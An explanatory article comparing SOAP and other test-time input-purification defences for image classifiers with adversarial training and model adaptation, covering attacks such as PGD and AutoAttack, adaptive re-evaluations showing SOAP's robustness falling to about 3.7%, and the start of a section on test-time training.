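# SOAP and other input purification defences compared with defences that adapt the model

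## Adversarial examples, adversarial training and defences that act at test time

An image classifier, nowadays nearly always a neural network, takes the pixel values of a picture and returns a score for each of a fixed set of classes. An adversarial example is a picture that somebody has changed slightly to make the classifier get it wrong. Researchers described the effect in deep networks in 2013 and have proposed many defences since. Most of these act during training. A smaller group acts at test time, when a picture arrives, by running an extra optimisation before the final prediction. These defences either change the picture, which is called input purification, or change the network, which is called model adaptation.

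The usual test dataset is CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes such as horse, frog and ship, with 10,000 pictures set aside for testing. Each picture is 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, which makes 3,072 numbers between 0 and 255. The attacker has a perturbation budget, written epsilon and most often set at 8/255 in the l-infinity norm. That norm measures only the largest single change, so the attacker can change all 3,072 numbers, each by at most 8. A red value of 120 in a photograph of a horse would lie between 112 and 128 after the attack, and the picture would nearly always still look like a horse to a person.

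On RobustBench, a public leaderboard introduced in *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a conventionally trained network has a clean accuracy of 94.78%, the share of unaltered test pictures it labels correctly. Its robust accuracy, the share it still labels correctly under the strongest attack anyone has tried, is 0.0%.

### How the attack works

What the attacker knows matters as much as the budget. Nearly all work on test-time defences assumes a white-box attacker, who knows the architecture, the weights and the full details of the defence. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) withhold only the random draws that a defence makes at prediction time, and the attacker still knows their distribution. The attacker also knows the image's true label. Assuming this much knowledge is reasonable because a defence that works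 only while its details are secret is worth little once they leak.

The standard attack is projected gradient descent, or PGD. It needs a loss $L(x, y; \theta)$, a number that grows as the network with weights $\theta$ gives the correct label $y$ less probability on picture $x$. The common choice is cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of that probability. Training lowers the loss by changing $\theta$. PGD raises it by changing $x$, in the loop that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made standard:

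1. Start at a random point within the budget around the original picture.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel value, that is, whether raising this value a little would raise or lower the loss.
3. Keep only the sign of each entry and move every value by a fixed step $\alpha$ in that direction.
4. Clip any value that has strayed outside the budget, or outside the range of a valid picture.
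5. Go back to step 2, for as many rounds as the attacker can afford.

In one line, with $\Pi$ for the clipping:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^{t} + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_{x} L(x^{t}, y; \theta))\big)$$

If the horse's red value starts at 121, the step is 2 and the gradient stays positive, the value rises to 123, 125, 127 and then 128, where it stays. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) needs less computation because it uses the whole budget in a single step.

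PGD is not guaranteed to find the worst picture in the box, because the loss surface has many separate peaks. Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several test pictures and found that the peaks it reached all had about the same height. They concluded that PGD is roughly as strong as any attack that relies on gradients can be. This has held up rather well for networks like theirs, but it fails for networks with misleading gradients, which turned out to include many published defences.

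### Adversarial training and what it costs

Adversarial training puts this attack inside the training loop. Ordinary training looks for weights that make the average loss small. Mądry and colleagues look for weights that make the average worst-case loss small:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(x+\delta,\, y;\, \theta)\Big]$$

The inner maximum in the formula is the attacker's problem, which PGD solves approximately. The outer minimum is normal training on the attacked pictures instead of the originals. Each round takes a batch of training pictures, runs PGD against the current network (7 steps of size 2 on CIFAR-10), and updates the weights on the result. The update treats the worst-case picture as fixed, even though it changes with the weights. Danskin's theorem permits this for smooth functions and exact maxima. Neither condition holds for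 these networks, so the justification is that the worst-case loss does go down in practice.

The resulting network kept 45.8% accuracy under 20 steps of PGD. Its clean accuracy was 87.3%, compared with 95.2% for the same architecture with normal training. That gap of about eight points is fairly typical. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared the 98 robust CIFAR-10 models on the leaderboard at this budget with normally trained networks of the same or a closely related architecture. The robust models had a mean clean accuracy of 87.49%, which was 7.59 points lower on average. The ten most robust models average 93.65% clean accuracy, while the best ordinary classifiers reach 99.5%.

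Adversarial training also needs more compute. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, put a training iteration with a 10-step attack at nine times the compute of a normal one. Robustness also tends to require a large network and a lot of training data. Methods built on single-step attacks need less compute but are prone to catastrophic overfitting, in which the network learns to resist the one-step attack and loses its resistance to all stronger ones. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) starts from a fast method that collapsed in half its runs and adds a safeguard against collapse. With the safeguard, a small network reaches 50.45% robust accuracy, and the only better result in the comparison comes from a multi-step method that needs several times the compute.

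The top entry on RobustBench for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 is a 2024 network by Bartoldson and colleagues, with 73.71% robust and 93.68% clean accuracy. Its training was at the high end for compute, taking more than $10^{21}$ arithmetic operations, and the training set included 300 million synthetic images. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still lists it first as of June 2026.

A score of 100% may be the wrong standard for judging the network's 73.71%, because some attacks change a picture so much that its original label no longer fits. Three members of the Bartoldson team, plus GPT-4, looked at the 2,629 attacked pictures that the network got wrong. The team classed 727 of them as invalid because the attack had blurred the object beyond recognition or turned it into something else. On these figures, an average person would score about 90% on the attacked test set, and the team's scaling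 laws level off near the same value. Three raters from the team itself are thin evidence, but the agreement between the two estimates lends them some support. Reaching that level by scale alone would take around $10^{30}$ operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best graphics processors of the time.

Brute force will not soon close the gap of perhaps 17 points, and there is also a loss of clean accuracy. A method that added even a few points to a trained network without retraining it would be useful.

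### Two places to optimise at test time

An adversarially trained network is static: once training ends, its weights stay as they are and it takes each input as it comes. A test-time defence starts from such a static model (or from an ordinary one) and optimises something when the input arrives. With $x$ now standing for whatever picture has come in, attacked or not, input purification solves

$$\min_{\delta}\; L(x+\delta;\, \theta)$$

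and hands the corrected picture $x+\delta$ to the unchanged classifier. Here $\delta$ is the defender's correction, usually under a size limit of its own, and the search for it is often just PGD run downhill. SOAP (Self-supervised Online Adversarial Purification) belongs here. Model adaptation solves

$$\min_{\Delta}\; L(x;\, \theta+\Delta)$$

and lets the altered network label the picture as it arrived. The change $\Delta$ may cover all the weights, as in some forms of test-time training, or only a small part of them, such as the scale and shift parameters of the normalisation layers. Some methods leave the weights alone and adjust normalisation statistics or intermediate activations, which counts as model adaptation too.

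The label $y$ no longer appears in either formula, because the defender doesn't know it and is using the classifier to predict it. The attacker does know the label, and so can maximise the loss on the true label, while the defender has to minimise a substitute. The defender could use the network's own prediction in place of the label, but if the attack has worked, that prediction is wrong, and the optimisation pushes the image further into the wrong class.

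That leaves losses that the defender can compute without a label. Many methods use a self-supervised loss, such as a second network's error in reconstructing the picture or in guessing the angle by which it has been rotated. *Fighting Gradients with Gradients* (Wang, Ju and colleagues, 2021) uses the entropy of the prediction, which measures how uncertain the prediction is. Such a loss can help only if the attack raises it as a side effect and lowering it again restores the right class. Neither condition follows from the definition. An attacker who knows the loss can try to break the first condition by searching for pictures that fool the classifier while the loss stays low.

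Wang and colleagues argue that test-time defences have an advantage because the defender moves last. The attacker must commit to an image before the defence adjusts, so the gradients used in the attack are already out of date. This is partly right, but the adjustment follows a rule that a white-box attacker knows. A classifier combined with a purifier or an adaptation step is still a single function from images to labels. The function is long and awkward, but the attacker can run it as often as they like. Moving last therefore helps only if the function is harder to fool, not just harder to differentiate.

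### Measuring what a defence adds

That distinction is difficult to draw in practice. True robust accuracy is the share of pictures for which no perturbation within the budget works, and computing it exactly is NP-hard even for a network with a single layer. Researchers run an attack instead and count the survivors. A surviving picture may be safe, or the attack may have missed, so the count is an upper bound on the true figure, and a weak attack gives a flattering one. The results of Mądry and colleagues for one and the same CIFAR-10 network make the point:

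| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 87.3% |
| 7-step PGD, computed on a normally trained copy | 86.0% |
| 7-step PGD, computed on an independently trained copy | 64.2% |
| One step (FGSM), computed on the network itself | 56.1% |
| 7-step PGD, computed on the network itself | 50.0% |
| 20-step PGD, computed on the network itself | 45.8% |

The two attacks computed on copies are transfer attacks, in which the attacker computes the perturbation on one model and tries it on another. Someone who had run only the first of these two would have concluded that the network was almost immune.

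PGD can fail even when it is run on the right network. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced many failures to the fixed step size and the cross-entropy loss. Their replacement, APGD (Auto-PGD), starts with a step size of twice the perturbation budget and checks its progress at intervals. If fewer than three quarters of the recent steps have raised the loss, or the highest loss found has stopped rising, it halves the step size and restarts from the image with the highest loss so far. The user only has to choose the number of iterations.

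The trouble with cross-entropy is that its gradient vanishes when a network is extremely confident. Multiplying all of a network's raw scores by a thousand changes none of its answers and can leave PGD with nothing but zeros to follow. APGD can therefore also use the difference of logits ratio,

$$\mathrm{DLR} = \frac{s_{\text{wrong}} - s_{\text{true}}}{s_{(1)} - s_{(3)}}$$

where $s_{\text{true}}$ is the raw score of the correct class, $s_{\text{wrong}}$ is the best score among the other classes, and $s_{(1)}$ and $s_{(3)}$ are the highest and third-highest scores overall. Any common factor cancels.

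AutoAttack is a fixed set of four attacks run in sequence, each only on the images that the earlier ones failed on. Two are versions of APGD with different losses. The third, FAB, searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the classification. The fourth, Square Attack, uses the network's output scores and no gradients. When Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers, they found lower robust accuracy than originally reported in all but two cases, and more than ten percentage points lower for 13 models.

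AutoAttack assumes gradients that point somewhere useful, and test-time defences tend to spoil them. A purifier puts a step $g$ in front of the classifier $f$, so the prediction is $f(g(x))$. If $g$ contains a rounding operation it has no usable gradient, and if it is a long optimisation loop the gradient may shrink to nothing or explode on the way back. Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which comes from Athalye and colleagues, runs the real $g$ forwards and replaces it with something simple only when computing gradients. For a purifier the natural choice is to pretend that $g$ does nothing, since its output looks much like its input:

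$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\big|_{x=\hat{x}} \;\approx\; \nabla_x f(x)\big|_{x=g(\hat{x})}$$

Each step of the attack is then slightly inaccurate, so the attack needs more steps, but it usually succeeds. The approximation gets worse the more the purifier changes the image.

If a defence adds noise or draws random crops, the gradient from a single run reflects only that run's random draws. Expectation over transformation (EoT) instead runs the defence $n$ times on the same picture with fresh random draws, computes a gradient $g_j$ for each run, and follows the average $(g_1 + \dots + g_n)/n$, so that the attack targets the defence's typical behaviour. This takes $n$ times as much computation, and the defence may already be slow.

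Athalye and colleagues used tools of this sort to examine nine defences from a single 2018 conference. Seven appeared strong because their gradients were unusable, and the attacks broke six of these completely and one partly. They also list signs that an attack is too weak: a single-step attack beats an iterative one, an attack without gradient access beats one that has it, or an attack with an unlimited budget sometimes fails.

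By 2020, nearly every paper proposing a new defence also tested it against an adaptive attack, which is an attack designed with knowledge of the defence. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues picked thirteen defences from leading conferences, almost all tested this way, and circumvented all of them. They needed no new techniques, but they had to study each defence separately and build the attack around its weak part. They concluded that this process cannot be automated.

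This is why the leaderboard of Croce and colleagues excludes classifiers that run an optimisation loop during inference. It also excludes networks with zero gradients and networks with random components. Passing gradients back through an optimisation loop is very difficult or takes a great deal of computation, and no standard attack works reliably across defences that use one, so a ranking that included them would favour whichever was hardest to attack properly. Croce and colleagues offer to lift the rule once a reliable standard test exists. Meanwhile, the leaderboard has a second column for the lowest robust accuracy that any attack has achieved. MeanSparse, a borderline design, shows why this column is needed. It adds an operator to the record network of Bartoldson and colleagues that thins out the network's internal features. Its robust accuracy is 75.28% under AutoAttack, which is why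 Bunzel names it the most robust model, but falls to 73.10% under APGD with BPDA, slightly below the original network's 73.71%.

Every test-time defence should be compared with its static model, the underlying network without the defence. A defence with 60% robust accuracy is impressive if its static model has 0% and harmful if its static model has 63%. The gain over the static model is the robust accuracy of the full defence minus that of the static model, each measured under the strongest attack known for it. Reusing an attack computed on the static model favours the defence, because the attack is strongest against the model it was computed on and merely transfers to the defended version. Even under the strongest known attacks, both figures are upper bounds on the true robust accuracy. The figure for the static model is probably close to the truth, after years of testing with AutoAttack,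 but the figure for a new and complicated defence may be far too high, so measured gains will tend to be too high as well.

SODEF, a 2021 defence, adds to a trained network a layer whose output a numerical solver computes for each input. Its static model has a robust accuracy of 66.56%. The SODEF paper reported 71.28% for the full defence under AutoAttack, a gain of 4.7 points. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (Croce, Gowal and colleagues, 2022), which re-examined nine such methods, also tested SODEF with perturbations computed on the static model. The defence's robust accuracy then fell to 64.20%, 2.4 points below that of the static model.

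## How SOAP cleans an input with a self-supervised loss

SOAP trains the classifier on a second task alongside classification, which provides the label-free loss that a purifier needs. Shi, Holtz and Mishne (2021), in *Online Adversarial Purification Based on Self-Supervised Learning*, built the method on an earlier finding that attacks shift the classifier's internal representation of a picture towards a wrong class. They reasoned that if a second task depends on the same representation, the shift should worsen performance on that task too, and that reversing this effect might also correct the classification.

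### One encoder and two heads

The network has three parts. An encoder $f$ turns the picture into a list of features. A classifier head $g$ turns the features into class scores, and an auxiliary head $h$ uses the same features for the self-supervised task. Training adjusts all three together on a weighted sum of the two losses:

$$\min_{\theta}\; L_{\text{cls}}\big(g(f(x)),\, y\big) + \alpha\, L_{\text{aux}}\big(h(f(x))\big)$$

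The training images contain random noise but no adversarial perturbations, so training doesn't require running an attack. Shi and colleagues found that small networks took about as long to train as with single-step FGSM adversarial training. Large networks took longer than with FGSM, but still much less time than with PGD adversarial training.

Ideally, the purifier would recover the clean original at test time, but several clean images can share the same attacked version, so the original cannot be uniquely determined. Shi and colleagues would therefore accept any nearby image with a low classification loss. They cannot compute that loss without the label, so they minimise the auxiliary loss and hope that the classification loss falls with it.

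The loop is PGD run downhill. It starts from a correction $\delta$ of zero and repeats

$$\delta \leftarrow \mathrm{clip}\big(\delta - \gamma \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L_{\text{aux}}(x+\delta))\big)$$

where $\gamma$ is the step size and the clipping keeps $\delta$ within a purification budget $\epsilon_{\text{pfy}}$ and the picture within the valid range. The minus sign follows the paper's pseudocode. The numbered equation for the same update has a plus sign, which would make the auxiliary loss worse, and since the text around it describes gradient descent, the plus is surely a misprint.

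On CIFAR-10 the purifier takes five steps of 4/255, which are fewer and larger than the attack's 20 steps of 2/255. Shi and colleagues found that many small steps tend to get stuck in a local minimum right next to the attacked image, while a few large ones escape it. Large steps leave some residue, and noise is added in training partly to make the network tolerate it.

### The three auxiliary losses

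The auxiliary task must respond to the shift an attack causes, provide a gradient for every pixel, be quick to compute and suit the data. Shi and colleagues tried three tasks but did not use all three on any dataset.

They used data reconstruction only on MNIST, a dataset of small greyscale pictures of handwritten digits. Here the auxiliary head is a decoder that tries to redraw the input from the features, and the loss is the squared difference between the picture and the redrawn version:

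$$L_{\text{aux}} = \lVert x - h(f(x+\eta)) \rVert_2^2$$

The noise $\eta$ is added during training but not at test time. SOAP uses only the decoder's reconstruction error to guide changes to the input, and does not pass the reconstruction itself to the classifier. In one of the paper's examples, the attack makes the network classify an 8 as a 3, and the decoder's output for the purified digit looks like an 8 again.

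SOAP does not use reconstruction for the colour photographs of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (a similar dataset with 100 classes), because autoencoders struggle with realistic pictures. Ma, Fu and colleagues (2025) tested it in *Rectifying Adversarial Sample with Low Entropy Prior for Test-Time Defense*. On CIFAR-10 with a small network, it reached 17.29% robust accuracy under PGD, about a third of what the better of the other two tasks achieved. Hoang, Krumscheid and colleagues (2026), in *PurSAMERE*, also consider SOAP's autoencoder too weak for CIFAR-10, and compute reconstruction error with a generative model instead.

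The second task is rotation prediction, which also serves in methods that fine-tune the network on each new input. The system makes four copies of the picture, turned by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, and the auxiliary head has to say which is which. With $x_\omega$ for the copy turned by $\omega$, the training loss is

$$L_{\text{aux}} = -\sum_{\omega} \log h(f(x_\omega))_\omega$$

that is, the cross-entropy summed over the four copies. For purification Shi and colleagues replaced it with the squared error between the predicted probabilities and the right answer, since the cross-entropy version tended to choose too small a purification budget. The task makes no sense on MNIST, where a 0 or an 8 looks the same upside down and a 6 turns into a 9.

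Label consistency, the third task, needs no extra head at all. It compares the raw class scores for two altered versions of the same picture, $a_1(x)$ and $a_2(x)$:

$$L_{\text{aux}} = \lVert g(f(a_1(x))) - g(f(a_2(x))) \rVert_2^2$$

In training, both versions of the image are made with random crops, flips and noise. At test time, the first is the unchanged input, so that every pixel receives a gradient, and the second is a fixed flip and crop of it, so that the two differ enough for a useful comparison. Of the self-supervised tasks, this one worked best on CIFAR-10. However, it cannot correct an input if the network gives the picture and its mirror image the same wrong scores, because the loss is then zero.

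### Choosing a budget for each picture

The defender doesn't know how large the attacker's perturbation is, or whether there is one. If the purification budget is too small, purification cannot neutralise the attack. Shi and colleagues measured the average auxiliary loss after purification for a range of budgets. They found that the loss falls as the budget grows, then levels off once the budget is slightly larger than the attacker's. Accuracy also improved when the purification budget was slightly larger than the attacker's.

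For each picture, SOAP runs the purifier once at each of several candidate budgets and keeps the smallest budget at which the auxiliary loss reaches its minimum. Croce and colleagues' 2022 study of test-time defences examined a configuration with eleven candidate budgets. With five steps per budget and two versions of the picture per step, purification takes 110 forward and 110 backward passes through the network, plus one forward pass to classify the result.

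The paper also gives "oracle" figures, for which Shi and colleagues chose the budget that gave the best accuracy on each picture. A real defender could not do this because it requires the true label. Under PGD on CIFAR-10, the oracle raises the small network's robust accuracy with label consistency from 51.42% to 62.29%, so better budget selection could have added at most 10.87 percentage points against that attack.

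### Two pixels

Suppose an attack with a budget of 8/255 has raised one red value in a photograph of a horse from 120 to 128, and a green value elsewhere from 60 to 68. The purifier takes five steps of 4 and has selected a budget of 8. It lowers the red value because the gradient of the auxiliary loss there is positive at every step, and raises the green value because the gradient there is always negative.

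| | Clean | Attacked | After step 1 | After step 2 | After steps 3 to 5 | Distance from clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red value | 120 | 128 | 124 | 120 | 120 | 0 |
| Green value | 60 | 68 | 72 | 76 | 76 | 16 |

Two steps use up the budget. The remaining three change a value only if the sign of its gradient flips as the rest of the image changes, so that the value can move back. The red value is back at its clean value, but the green one is 16/255 away from its own, twice as far as the attacker alone could have moved it.

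Scattered errors of this kind do little harm, because the network was trained with noise that had a standard deviation of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 25 on the scale used here. But it was not trained with errors of 16 at thousands of pixels, all in the direction that favours the wrong class. An attacker who learned to steer the purifier would in effect have twice the perturbation budget.

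In *Robust Overfitting Does Matter*, Tang and Zhang (2024) encountered this doubling with their own purifier, which takes a single step of 8/255 away from the class the network predicts. That class is wrong if the attack has succeeded, but if the network has withstood the attack, the step moves the picture away from the right class and leaves it like one attacked with a budget of 16/255. Their network was unusually good at withstanding FGSM, with 94.41% accuracy, and adding the purifier cut this to 61.41%.

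### Results against attacks on the classifier alone

For their main tables, Shi and colleagues computed attacks on the classification loss of the network without its purifier and then purified the attacked pictures, so these are transfer attacks. The budget was 8/255 on the CIFAR datasets and 0.3 on MNIST, where pixel values run from 0 to 1 and digits remain legible under much larger changes. The table gives robust accuracy under PGD. The column for SOAP without purification shows the static model, which is the jointly trained network with the purifier switched off.

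| Dataset and network | Auxiliary task | Conventional training | SOAP without purification | SOAP | PGD adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small fully connected | Reconstruction | 0.49% | 0.58% | 61.88% | 57.07% |
| MNIST, convolutional (CNN) | Reconstruction | 0.00% | 27.54% | 84.92% | 93.22% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | Rotation | 0.00% | 0.47% | 38.53% | 42.11% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | Label consistency | 0.00% | 0.15% | 51.42% | 42.11% |
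| CIFAR-10, Wide-ResNet-28 | Rotation | 0.00% | 8.52% | 51.90% | 41.50% |
| CIFAR-10, Wide-ResNet-28 | Label consistency | 0.00% | 3.55% | 53.58% | 41.50% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | Label consistency | 0.01% | 0.01% | 27.55% | 20.04% |
| CIFAR-100, Wide-ResNet-28 | Label consistency | 0.06% | 0.49% | 37.53% | 21.34% |

On MNIST, whether SOAP or adversarial training does better depends on the network. The small fully connected network lacks the capacity adversarial training needs, so its clean accuracy drops to 76.82%, compared with 97.56% under SOAP. On the CNN, which has enough capacity, adversarial training beats SOAP by more than eight points. Defense-GAN, an older purifier that replaces the input with the closest image a generative network can produce, beat SOAP on both networks (84.10% and 91.93%).

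SOAP's most persuasive results are on CIFAR-10. With label consistency, purification raises the ResNet-18's accuracy under attack from 0.15% to 51.42%, nine points above adversarial training. Its clean accuracy is also ten points higher (84.07% against 74.23%). Nearly all of the gain in robustness comes from the test-time step, since joint training alone leaves the network almost defenceless.

The comparison slightly favours SOAP because the adversarially trained network is weak. The layer sizes Shi and colleagues list for their ResNet-18 add up to fewer than 200,000 weights. Tang and Zhang's ResNet-18 has 11 million, and with PGD adversarial training it reached 48.91% accuracy under the same kind of attack and 84.54% on clean inputs. Against that baseline, SOAP's lead on this architecture would shrink to two or three points, though SOAP might also do better on the larger network.

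SOAP did best against attacks that change the image least. Carlini-Wagner (CW) and DeepFool both look for the smallest perturbation that changes the classification, here measured by its overall size (the l2 norm) rather than its largest entry. Under CW, purification raises the ResNet-18's accuracy from 0.00% to 73.95%, while adversarial training reaches 3.14%. These attacked images lie just across the boundary between two classes, so almost any shift has a fair chance of moving them back. Ma and colleagues later recorded 70.37% for SOAP under AutoAttack, which is higher than under PGD, although AutoAttack is normally the stronger test. The cause is probably the same, since AutoAttack, as Croce and colleagues point out, does not aim to make the network more confident in a wrong answer once it has one.

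The discussion so far treats SOAP as a substitute for adversarial training that takes less compute. Every SOAP figure in the table comes from a network trained without adversarial examples, so the table does not measure what purification would add to an adversarially trained classifier. Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2019) combined self-supervision with adversarial training in *Using Self-Supervised Learning Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*. They added rotation prediction to PGD adversarial training and reported large gains over the 44.8% robust accuracy of adversarial training alone. However, their network stays fixed at test time.

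### The auxiliary-aware attack

Shi and colleagues did consider an attacker who knows about the purifier. Such an attacker, they thought, would look for pictures that fool the classifier while the auxiliary loss is already low, so that the purifier sees nothing to repair. In their attack, PGD climbs a combined objective:

$$\max_{x}\; L_{\text{cls}}(x, y) - \beta\, L_{\text{aux}}(x)$$

When $\beta$ is zero, this is the ordinary attack. A positive $\beta$ makes the attacker favour images with a low auxiliary loss, and a negative $\beta$ makes the attacker raise both the classification loss and the auxiliary loss.

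Increasing the weight of the auxiliary term did not strengthen the attack, whether $\beta$ was negative or positive. With negative values, accuracy after purification rose for all three tasks as the weight grew. With positive values, it rose for reconstruction and label consistency and stayed about level for rotation prediction. Shi and colleagues' explanation is that the auxiliary term obscures the gradient of the classification loss, which weakens the attack on the classifier more than it helps against the purifier. They concluded that knowing the defence gives an attacker no advantage, and the abstract calls SOAP robust even against attackers who know about it.

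The explanation may well be right, but the conclusion doesn't follow. An attacker who is free to choose $\beta$ can always choose zero, so the best attack in this family is at least as strong as the ordinary one. If accuracy rises on both sides of zero, the optimiser is working poorly with the extra term. This is a weakness of the attack method, and a different method might not have it. Croce and colleagues say that an adaptive attack on a test-time defence should be stronger than its non-adaptive counterpart, and needs more work if it isn't.

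Another problem with the objective is that it omits the purification loop. Both losses are computed on the picture before purification, but the prediction depends on the purified picture. A low auxiliary loss is one way to get a wrong answer through the purifier, but an attacker would also succeed with a picture that has a high auxiliary loss and that the purifier moves to another wrong class. Nothing in the objective favours such pictures, and a positive $\beta$ penalises them.

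In 2018, Athalye and colleagues described a cleaner way to make a purifier inactive. They write the input as $x = r(z)$, where $r$ produces only pictures that the purifier leaves unchanged, and search over $z$. The attacker can then leave the purification loop out of the calculation and follow ordinary gradients through the classifier. It is not obvious how to build such a function for SOAP, and a penalty term is a much looser substitute.

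### The 2022 re-test

Croce and colleagues' attack does run the purifier. They used the released code and the pretrained ResNet-18 with label consistency, SOAP's strongest task on CIFAR-10, and tested on the first 1,000 test pictures. Clean accuracy after purification was 83.7%. To check their set-up, they repeated the FGSM transfer attack and got 54.5%, a little above the published 51.02%.

They then attacked the full defence with APGD and BPDA. BPDA's usual shortcut, computing gradients as if the purifier did nothing, is surprisingly close to exact for SOAP because the purifier's correction is a sum of fixed steps, and the input affects only their signs. A small enough change to the input flips none of the signs, so the correction stays the same and the purified image changes by the same amount as the input. A slightly larger change flips some of the signs, each of which can move a pixel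 by 8/255, and can also change which of the eleven budgets SOAP selects. The gradient does not reflect these jumps, so an attacker who follows it keeps taking steps that the purifier partly disrupts.

Croce and colleagues dealt with this by aiming at the whole path. If $x_1, \dots, x_T$ are the pictures that the purifier passes through, ending with the purified picture $x_T$, their attack follows the average gradient

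$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla_x L_{\text{cls}}(x, y)\Big|_{x = x_t}$$

This pushes all the intermediate pictures towards misclassification. If the classifier gets them all wrong, it matters much less exactly where the purifier stops or which way a few pixels jump.

After 1,000 iterations of this attack, SOAP's robust accuracy fell to 3.7%. The static model scores 0.0%, so the gain is 3.7 points, compared with 51 in the original table. Adversarial training scored 42.11% on the same architecture under 20-step PGD. A better attack would lower that figure, but probably not by much, since Tang and Zhang's adversarially trained ResNet-18 fell from 48.91% under 20-step PGD to 43.3% under AutoAttack. SOAP is therefore no substitute for adversarial training on CIFAR-10, at least with this network and this auxiliary task. Croce and colleagues did not repeat the attack on MNIST or with rotation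 prediction, but there is little reason to expect those variants to resist it.

The purification that gains these 3.7 points made inference take 518 times as long as a plain prediction. Shi and colleagues had called the extra computation at test time practically negligible per sample, which is understandable in absolute terms, since Ma and colleagues measured 0.69 seconds per CIFAR-10 picture. But the factor of 518 matters more to anyone who has to classify millions of pictures.

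SOAP's original tables already showed one of the warning signs that Athalye and colleagues listed in 2018, a single-step attack that beats an iterative one. With purification, the single-step attack FGSM lowered accuracy more than the iterative attack PGD in six of the eight comparisons on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The difference was tiny for the ResNet-18 with label consistency, which had 51.02% accuracy under FGSM and 51.42% under PGD. But without purification, PGD was much stronger, reducing the same network's accuracy to 0.15%, compared with 22.81% under FGSM.

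So purification removed the whole advantage of the stronger attack. This is probably because 20 steps of PGD fit the perturbation closely to the unpurified network, and the purifier then changes the image enough to spoil the fit. FGSM's perturbation is less closely fitted, so purification weakens it less. If so, the 51% measures how poorly a PGD perturbation survives being altered, and is a poor guide to what happens when the attacker accounts for the purifier.

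SOAP assumes that attacks on the classifier also raise the auxiliary loss. The attacks in the paper's plots do this as a side effect, and purification brings the loss back down to about the level of clean images. But those attacks weren't designed to keep the loss low, so the plots don't show whether the assumption holds against attacks that are.

### Later tests

Shi and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply. Ma and colleagues ran the averaged-gradient attack again in 2025, with the same settings and label consistency as the auxiliary task:

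| Network | No defence | SOAP | SOAP with the add-on by Ma and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 4.0% | 3.6% | 18.7% |
| Wide-ResNet-28 | 17.2% | 11.3% | 20.5% |

The SOAP figure for the small network is almost the same as the 3.7% from 2022, and the one for the large network is new. The figures without defence are too high, which makes purification look slightly harmful on the small network and more harmful on the large one. Elsewhere in the same paper, conventionally trained networks of both types score 0.00% under PGD, and the jointly trained ResNet-18 with its purifier switched off scores 0.03% under AutoAttack. Against the strongest attacks, SOAP probably still adds three or four points on the small network. On the large one, where Shi and colleagues found 3.55% without purification, it may add eight or more, but under an attack that nobody seems to have tuned for that network.

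The add-on adds the entropy of the prediction to SOAP's loop. Ma and colleagues observed that networks often misclassify attacked pictures with high confidence. Their purifier therefore first changes the picture to make the network less certain, which should move the picture back towards the boundary between classes. It then changes the picture again to make the network more certain, ideally of the right class. Both stages also lower the auxiliary loss, and the purifier repeats them up to five times, which raises purification time from 0.69 to 3.03 seconds per picture.

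The resulting 18.7% is hard to interpret. Ma and colleagues partly attribute the improvement to the two opposed stages making it harder for an attacker to identify the direction of the gradient. That is roughly the definition of an obfuscated gradient, and defences that work for this reason tend to fail once somebody designs an attack around them. The attack they used predates the add-on, and one better fitted to it would probably lower the figure. Even 18.7% is less than half of what adversarial training achieved in the original SOAP paper.

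Tang and Zhang's 2024 comparison, published two years after the re-test, still uses the old figures, listing SOAP at 51.42% under PGD on CIFAR-10. In the same table, their own purifier scores 79.06% under 20-step PGD, 80.5% under 100 steps and 61.41% under FGSM. They attribute the low FGSM figure to the doubled budget. That is a plausible partial explanation, but SOAP's tables also showed lower accuracy under FGSM than under PGD, with a much smaller gap.

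## Fine-tuning the classifier on each new input

SOAP lowers a self-supervised loss by changing the picture, but a defender can instead use the gradient of the same loss to update the network's weights. The idea comes from work on unattacked pictures. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Test-Time Training with Self-Supervision for Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, wanted a classifier that copes with test pictures unlike its training pictures, such as photographs with fog or motion blur. They reasoned that even one unlabelled picture gives some information about the conditions it comes from, so the network could learn from it before predicting a label.

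### Test-time training

The network has the same three parts as SOAP's, with rotation prediction as the auxiliary task, and training minimises the sum of the two losses. For each test picture, Sun and colleagues then do the following:

1. Start from the weights that training produced.
2. Make a batch of copies of the picture with random crops, flips and rotations, and compute the rotation loss on them.
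3. Take one gradient step on the encoder's weights to lower that loss, with a learning rate of 0.001.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with fresh copies until the encoder has had ten gradient steps.
5. Classify the picture with the updated encoder and the old classification head.
6. Throw the updated weights away, so that the next picture starts from the trained ones again.

The classification head stays the same, so any benefit has to come from better features. Sun and colleagues had to replace batch normalisation, which rescales features using their averages over a batch, because those averages are unreliable when the batch contains only copies of one picture.

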